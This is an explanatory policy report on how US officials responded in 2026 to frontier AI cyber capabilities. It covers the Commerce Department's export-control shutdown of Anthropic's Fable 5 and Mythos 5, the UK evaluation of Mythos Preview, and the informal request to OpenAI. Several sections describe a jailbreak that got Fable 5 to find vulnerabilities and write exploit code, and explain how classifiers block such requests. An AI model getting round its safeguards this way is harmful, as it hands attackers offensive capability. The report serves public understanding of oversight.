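# How Governments Respond to Concerns About Frontier AI Capabilities: Orders, Informal Requests, Reviews and Published Findings

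## The forms a government response can take

When a tester reports that a new AI model may help attackers break into computer systems, the official who receives the report has four main options: order the developer to restrict the model, privately ask the developer to hold it back, have government staff test it before the public can use it, or publish the testers' findings without ordering anything. American officials used all four in 2026. The choice affects how quickly anything changes and how much the developer and the public learn about the reasons.

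The worry is usually about a frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Such models read and write code very well, and a model that can find security flaws to fix them can also find flaws to exploit. A capability concern is the worry that a model can do something dangerous like this, whether or not harm has occurred.

### Capabilities, safeguards and jailbreaks

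Many capability concerns start from an evaluation, in which testers set a model a series of tasks and record how many it completes. For example, the British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. The institute used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model could complete any task before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22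 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the institute had run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the new model directly with older ones.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was an easier target than most real networks. However, performance was still rising when the model reached the institute's limit on computing effort, so an attacker with more computing power might get better results. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once someone had given it access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, so officials who have to act on such a report have only partial evidence of what the model can do.

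Developers try to keep dangerous capabilities out of users' reach with safeguards such as refusal training, input and output filters, and account monitoring. A jailbreak is a way to get the model to do what these safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that perfect resistance is probably out of reach for any developer at present. The company's stated aim was to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to catch the rest through monitoring. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks still matters, because a report that "the model has been jailbroken" could describe a minor failure or a total one.

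A capability concern can be about the underlying model or only about its safeguards. Anthropic's concern about Mythos Preview was about the model itself, which it judged too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release until better safeguards existed. Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, went on sale with safeguards. When the Commerce Department restricted it in June 2026, Anthropic understood the concern to be that someone had found a way around them. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been unwilling to address the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

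Concerns about a model's safeguards and concerns about the model itself call for different remedies. If only the safeguards are weak, the developer may be able to repair them while the model stays on sale, and it makes sense to ask whether the jailbreak gives an attacker anything that rival models do not already offer. If the concern is the model itself, repairing the safeguards may not be enough, because they can fail and anyone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) can run it without the developer's filters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), took the stricter approach. It defined "dual-use foundation models" by the serious risks they could pose to security or public health, and it included models whose developers had added safeguards against harmful uses.

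### The four forms compared

An immediate order is a binding restriction that takes effect before the developer has had a hearing. An informal request has no legal force of its own, and officials usually make it in private. Pre-release review is government testing of a model before the public can use it. A published finding is a public report on a model's capabilities or risks that does not require anyone to act. The table shows the usual pattern for each, though individual cases differ.

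| Form | Who acts | Does it bind? | Speed | What the developer learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate order | A department with legal power over the product or its export | Yes, at once | Hours | The restriction, and sometimes little of the evidence | That access has changed; the evidence may stay secret |
| Informal request | Senior officials | No, though refusal may carry risks | Hours or days, if the developer agrees | Whatever the officials choose to tell it | Often nothing, unless someone talks |
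| Pre-release review | A testing body or security agency | Only where a law or contract makes it binding | Days or weeks | Often the test results, in confidence | Often only that testing takes place |
| Published finding | A testing body | No | Days or weeks, once testing is done | The findings | The results and the general method, minus hazardous detail |

These forms overlap in practice. A review that finds something alarming may lead to a private request, and a developer that receives a request from an official who can issue orders will have that power in mind when it answers. Governments can also review models under rules they have not published. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and had not published it by 10 September.

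### The bodies involved

In the United States, different offices hold the power to impose binding restrictions and the expertise to test AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Commerce Department's export controls, which can restrict who may receive a technology. *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that BIS officials helped draft the letter Anthropic received in June 2026.

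The testers work elsewhere in the same department, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In September 2026, President Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the center has since been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also gives this small office, which tests the industry's products, the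 job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

CAISI's independence came into question in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to two White House figures. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November an Associated Press investigation, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The halt in publication matters because no other US civilian body has the same remit to produce published findings.

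The two White House figures are Sean Cairncross, head of the Office of the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both offices coordinate policy across government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the cyber director's office, which holds records of the framework, declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence service, works mostly in secret. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review framework and appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The benchmarks used for that decision are classified.

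The UK AI Security Institute tests models and publishes results. Its report on Mythos Preview ended with advice to organisations about security updates and access controls, and placed no duty on Anthropic. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is closer to a regulator because it supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, a binding law written for AI.

### Process, evidence and authority

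People may object to a government's handling of a model for different reasons. One complaint concerns due process, the procedural protection owed to a party before or soon after government deprives it of something. Due process gives a developer notice, reasons, a chance to answer and an impartial decision. Another complaint concerns how much of the evidence outsiders can see and check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) stresses this point and warns against accepting the outputs of high-stakes AI on "institutional faith". A third complaint concerns legitimacy, which depends on whether the deciding body has legal authority and answers to anyone for how it uses that authority.

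An agency could give a developer full reasons and a fair hearing in private, which would satisfy the requirement of due process but not that of publication. Public argument often treats these requirements as one. When Anthropic objected to the June 2026 order, it asked for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That request covers authority, evidence and procedure, and a government could meet one part without the others.

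### From the 2023 reporting rule to Mythos Preview

The first systematic American attempt to learn about dangerous capabilities was a reporting requirement. In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Within 90 days, Commerce was to require companies developing dual-use foundation models to report their training plans and the security around them, who held the model weights and how well they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a system's flaws by attacking it as an adversary would. Until NIST had written guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any they had run on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities.

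Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order's duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The order used computing power as a proxy for capability because a company can count operations before anyone has tested the finished model.

In January 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the administration was about to put the requirement into effect. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The rule fell short of that because it required developers to report but not to wait for an answer, and the reports covered the companies' own tests, for which there was no common standard yet.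 The rule was binding, like an order, and produced information, like a review, but developers still decided whether to release their systems.

Biden's order lasted about a year, until Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called the Biden policies "overreaching and harmful". In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute, the testing body set up under Biden, into CAISI, and promised to free innovators from the old standards. CAISI was expected to turn from safety to acceleration, but it kept evaluating models, including one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*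 describes an apparent shift over these years from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattack.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the fault. Anthropic said it had no plans to make the model generally available. It gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws first.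 Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting its model as powerful, but the AI Security Institute's tests independently supported the claim that it was more capable than earlier models.

That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks to warn them about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting three days later. The administration was already in court with Anthropic because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the warning was about the financial system and unrelated to that dispute. The meeting left "no rules, no written record, and no public statement", according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an essay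 on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog.

It is still unclear whether the government asked Anthropic to hold the model back. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that the company had agreed to do so "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic mentioned discussions with officials in its announcement, but said it was delaying the release because it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Both accounts could be true, since a company may decide to wait and then assure officials that it will. Without a written request to consult, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is acting on its own caution or under an informal government restriction.

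A more formal step followed in May 2026, when NIST announced that CAISI had made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024, which CAISI had since renegotiated. Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models. Five leading developers had now voluntarily agreed to government testing.

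## The case for immediate orders under national security law

Voluntary testing agreements, such as those the five leading developers had made by May 2026, do not give a government the power to take a model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department claimed that power under export control law and used it against two Anthropic models three days after their release.

The case for acting so quickly rests on how fast a dangerous capability can spread. A developer can release a model to hundreds of millions of people within days, and someone who finds a way around its safeguards can share the method in minutes. If an agency must first give notice, take comments and hold a hearing, attackers may use the method before it finishes. Officials can also lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, as Commerce did here after 18 days, but nobody can retrieve stolen data or a working attack tool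 once it has spread.

Advance notice can also do harm. Announcing that a model's safeguards have a serious hole alerts attackers to look for it. It also sets a deadline for anyone who wants to copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. In principle, a confidential letter with immediate effect avoids both problems. But a large shutdown is hard to keep secret, and in June Anthropic published its understanding of the reason the same evening.

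Existing law also lets officials act without waiting for Congress to pass a statute on AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, relied on this point before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers tempted to bypass the voluntary route in the president's June executive order now knew about them. On this view, a binding power makes voluntary review work better even if officials seldom use it, because a developer that refuses to cooperate risks having it used against them.

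David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, described the June order as a last resort. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that he wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic refused either to fix a flaw or to withdraw the model, and that it wanted to lift the restriction once the company had fixed the flaw. New Kerala (2026) quotes him as finding it "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could deny that a jailbreak "allowing operability of a cyber weapon" was serious. If Sacks was right about the flaw and the refusal, the government gave the order only after the company had turned down a request, and planned to end the restriction when the danger had passed.

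### From release to reversal

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners doing defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sources told Fox Business that the government had described the release to Anthropic as the first test case for the new executive order.

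Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. A person close to the White House told the news outlet Semafor that Amazon had passed this finding to the government and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with the administration. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's involvement, and told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

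On Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic to raise their concerns. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and within hours Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. The company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies because he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for these "trusted partners", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. In the letter granting this permission, Lutnick also wrote, "I reserve the right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements", according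 to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

Published accounts differ on why Commerce acted. In the letter of 12 June, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He gave no supporting facts, according to a Bloomberg story carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Sacks and Anthropic both attributed the order to the jailbreak. A source told Semafor that the administration had acted "partly" on suspicion that a China-linked group had gained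 access to Mythos 5, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak. Semafor also reported American concern that a partner with access to Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, had close links to China.

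The reason for the order matters because different reasons call for different remedies. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is a weak reason to restrict Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Chinese access to Mythos 5 would be a strong reason, but a better filter on Fable 5 would not prevent it. Lutnick lifted the order in stages, which suggests that both concerns played a part. Approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and Fable 5 returned once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards.

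### How a licence requirement became a shutdown

American export controls usually work by BIS placing an item on the Commerce Control List, after which exporters need a licence to send it to certain destinations. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have added model weights to the list, but BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. Commerce therefore had no existing entry on the list for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

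BIS can fill such a gap with an is-informed letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for a named export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had already used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter was the first to control access to an AI model.

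Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One is a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation on military intelligence, 15 CFR 744.22, titled *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. Paragraph (b) lets BIS require a licence by individual notice where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and two further groups of countries. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard. This definition covers Russia's GRU, which the regulation lists by name, but not an ordinary criminal gang.

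The other provision, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires the commerce secretary to control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required". However, the power covers only technology that the government has identified under subsection (a), which calls for an interagency process that includes a public comment period (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*).

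Kessler told the committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. When BIS issues is-informed letters, he said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a licence. His answer is consistent with section 744.22, which sets out no such process for individual notices. It is harder to reconcile with section 4817, unless the government had identified the technology in an earlier proceeding. Four House members asked Lutnick about this on 18 June.

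The order reached much further than the countries in section 744.22. It required a licence before Anthropic could export the models anywhere or transfer them to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The Harvard essay calls the choice of regulation odd for this reason. A customer in a friendly country might pass its access to a Chinese or Russian agency, and the regulation exists to prevent that kind of diversion. This could be a defence of the order, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any product that a foreign military might want.

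The order applied to people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the restriction covered a student on a visa in Boston and Anthropic's foreign engineers as well as a customer in Paris.

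Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. The company therefore cut off all users, including Americans. It could have applied for a licence through the bureau's online portal, but under section 744.22 officials start with a presumption of denial. It got relief through Lutnick's later letters instead.

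### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Fable 5 users send prompts and receive answers over the internet, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic or its cloud providers run. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The order's legality depends largely on whether that access counts as an export.

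Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the legal framework "facially plausible". How plausible it is depends on what the government wants to control. The law fits the model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and it might shut out some of the researchers the company needed to repair the flaw.

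The government could also try to control what the model writes. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, some of which are tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this definition arguably covers a model's answer that would help someone build such a tool. This is the government's best argument for restricting ordinary users, because an answer plainly reaches the person who asked for it. It would still not justify blocking every foreign user from every kind of answer unless Anthropic's filters were failing to stop dangerous answers.

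A ban on all access has the weakest legal basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* covers inspection that "reveals" technology or source code to a foreign person, and spoken or written exchanges of technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sees none of the model's weights, design or source code. According to the Harvard essay, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The bureau has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

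Commerce might answer that distillation makes access to a model as good as possession, since a rival could rebuild much of the model from enough of its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities by querying them on a large scale. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, although it is slow and difficult. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model one.

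The essay also argues that the theory about the model's answers probably cannot justify this order. Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models by name. It did not mention particular kinds of answer or the controlled items that such answers might help someone build.

Section 4817, the statute that Lutnick cited, contains another limit. It forbids the secretary to use its powers on anything protected by the provision of American sanctions law that exempts "informational materials" from government control. The Harvard essay discusses this exemption but describes it as a limit that the export rules lack. If a court decided that Fable 5 or its answers were informational materials, the exemption would undercut at least one of the two legal grounds for the order.

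Supporters of tighter controls have said that the law does not reach remote access. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would give BIS power over remote use of controlled items. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS does not currently consider cloud services to be exports. The bill's sponsor, Lawler (2026), said in *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". On 25 June, with the order on Anthropic still in force, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged Congress to close this "loophole". The bill shows that even those who wanted such a power saw a gap in the law, though it does not prove that Commerce lacked the power, because legislators sometimes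 write down a power that an agency already has.

Commerce's authority seems sound over the model's weights, arguable over some dangerous answers and doubtful over general use of a hosted model. If the doubts about general use are right, the letter may have required a licence only for sending the weights abroad or giving foreign staff access to them, and Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving its customers. Anthropic had little reason to test that reading because it would have risked criminal penalties. Commerce withdrew the order a week after the company Legion Legaltech challenged it in court.

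### The dispute over the flaw

Even if Commerce had the legal power, using it made sense only if the flaw was serious. Sacks and Anthropic agree that testers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how much this would have helped an attacker and about what the company did when officials complained.

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, Anthropic's main reason for thinking Fable 5 safe enough to sell had failed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much less serious problem. According to the company, the government had given it only "verbal evidence", and the method essentially consisted of asking the model to review a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic also said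 that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it saw were minor and already known.

By 30 June Anthropic had run the same tasks on other models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the older and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method exposed nothing unique to Mythos 5 and gave access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked as a precaution.

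These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. The tests also covered only the outputs Amazon's researchers had obtained, so they cannot rule out that a more determined user could have taken the method further and drawn out abilities that only the new model had.

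Two outside specialists supported Anthropic's reading, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts for defensive work and no mass exploitation. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models.

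Kessler said that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate. CAISI may have reached this view only after the order, and strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw. But the government's case would be easier to assess if officials had explained what their evaluation found.

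The two sides also describe the telephone calls of 12 June differently. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Politico reported that Amodei argued in three calls that the bypass was not a real jailbreak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026).

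The two accounts may be compatible, although Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks they cannot both be true (Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). Amodei could have declined to withdraw the model within 90 minutes because he thought the flaw minor, while remaining willing to repair it. Officials who thought the flaw grave would have taken this as a refusal. The administration's own statements also conflicted. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", but on 19 June President Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and responded very quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

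Anthropic changed the product by working with the government to train a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. This smaller AI system monitors conversations and blocks suspect requests. The company says the classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known method and is little evidence of how the model would resist a new one.

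The repair's new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic did not say how many more. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Moussouris had predicted a similar trade-off, writing that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

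### What the shutdown gained and what it cost

The shutdown kept foreign adversaries from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through Anthropic's service for 18 days, and in that time the company closed the gap that Amazon had found. The value of this delay depends on what attackers could do without these models. Krikorian points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Chinese developers also released capable models with downloadable weights around the time of the order, which no letter to Anthropic could affect. He grants that none of this proves other models are equal to Mythos 5, and that "friction and time" are worth something.

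For the jailbreak alone, the order's security gain looks small, because other models on the market could reproduce everything that Anthropic says Amazon's report contained. The order may have been worth much more if a Chinese group did have access to Mythos 5. Anthropic describes the model as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws, so cutting off a hostile user would matter even if weaker tools remained available. The public evidence for the group's access is an anonymous report.

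The government's clearest gain was influence over Anthropic. When it announced the end of the controls, the company promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. It also began drafting a shared scale of jailbreak severity with other companies. Some of this continued existing work. Even so, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to avoid another sudden shutdown.

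Much of the immediate burden fell on people who defend computer systems. Security specialists routinely ask a model to find a flaw and write a short demonstration that it is real, so they know which flaws to fix first. The order took away the most powerful tools for this work. Over the following weekend, more than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and nearly 150 had soon signed.

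Krikorian gives figures for what defenders can do with such models. The Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found in a single release of the browser, and by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects. These figures show how useful the models are, but they do not measure what defenders lost under the June order, which did not name Mythos Preview. Maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws, so a pause of less than three weeks in finding new ones may have done limited damage.

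The signatories worry more about the longer-term effect on developers. Stamos said that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". A developer that fears losing its product overnight may remove its models' ability to find flaws altogether, and defenders would then lose a tool that Chinese developers and state hacking groups will probably keep building. Foreign users face a related risk. European officials and other American allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington for access to the models.

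Clear standards would reduce these costs, since a developer could judge in advance which flaws might trigger an order. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across government. At the same hearing, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". In a letter in August, the U.S. Senate (2026) was still asking the administration what public process and standards it used to restrict models.

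By September, Lutnick considered the matter settled. "We trust Anthropic," he said in an interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). "They've done what we asked."

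## The case for informal requests to developers

In June 2026, while its order against Anthropic was still in force, the Trump administration obtained a similar restriction from OpenAI by asking for it. OpenAI objected publicly but agreed to offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of approved customers. It released the models to everyone on 9 July.

A private request has practical advantages over an order. Officials can make it by telephone as soon as they see a worrying test result, and they do not need a legal theory about whether using a hosted model counts as an export. They can limit the request to one model and withdraw it with another call. If they ask before the release, customers do not lose a tool they already use, as Anthropic's customers did when Fable 5 went offline in a single evening. The developer can also bargain by offering a shorter delay, a larger group of users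 or a stronger filter.

### Wu's defence of agency threats

*Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) is the main theoretical defence of governing by informal request. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that officials sometimes do better to warn an industry than to write rules for it. He uses "threat" to mean a letter, speech or private meeting in which officials describe the conduct they want and give some warning of what may follow, which excludes a report that only gives information. Wu thinks threats work best when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are "highly unclear and evolving", and he finds them much harder to justify in settled industries.

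Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, sets out Wu's case for agency threats in order to attack it. Wu argues that without threats, an agency can respond to a new technology only by making law or leaving the industry alone. If it makes law, it fixes a decision for years based on poor information, and court challenges then prolong the uncertainty. If it does nothing, companies settle their habits and business models before the public has any say. A threat is faster, and the agency can usually withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong. A company that thinks the agency is mistaken can refuse and see whether the agency follows through.

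One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use any application. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. Madison River soon settled and paid $15,000. The FCC adopted formal rules only in 2010, after six more years of experience with the problem. Brito objects that courts repeatedly found that the FCC lacked the authority to make such rules, so Powell had used a threat to get something he could not have ordered.

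Frontier AI fits Wu's description of a fast-changing industry. The 2023 reporting rule used a fixed threshold for training computing power, which could miss a smaller model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. In June 2026, agencies were still drafting the voluntary review framework that President Trump had ordered that month, so officials had no settled procedure for dealing with a model that already worried them.

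Brito rejects Wu's choice between lawmaking and inaction because an agency can also investigate, hold workshops or issue an emergency rule. He adds that officials who know too little to write a good rule also know too little to make a good threat, and that a company that complies with either is harmed if the officials are wrong. These are good reasons to gather facts, but an investigation does not keep a model off the market in the meantime. An emergency rule could, if the agency had legal power over the release, but the Commerce Department's power over hosted models was doubtful.

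Brito also doubts that officials, who have reputations to protect, withdraw threats as readily as Wu expects. In the GPT-5.6 case, officials dropped their request within about two weeks.

### The GPT-5.6 request

OpenAI had been discussing the release of its next model with the administration since before the order against Anthropic, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Officials had already seen what the model could do. The White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy then asked OpenAI to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. The source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and denied that they had adopted a generally stricter policy.

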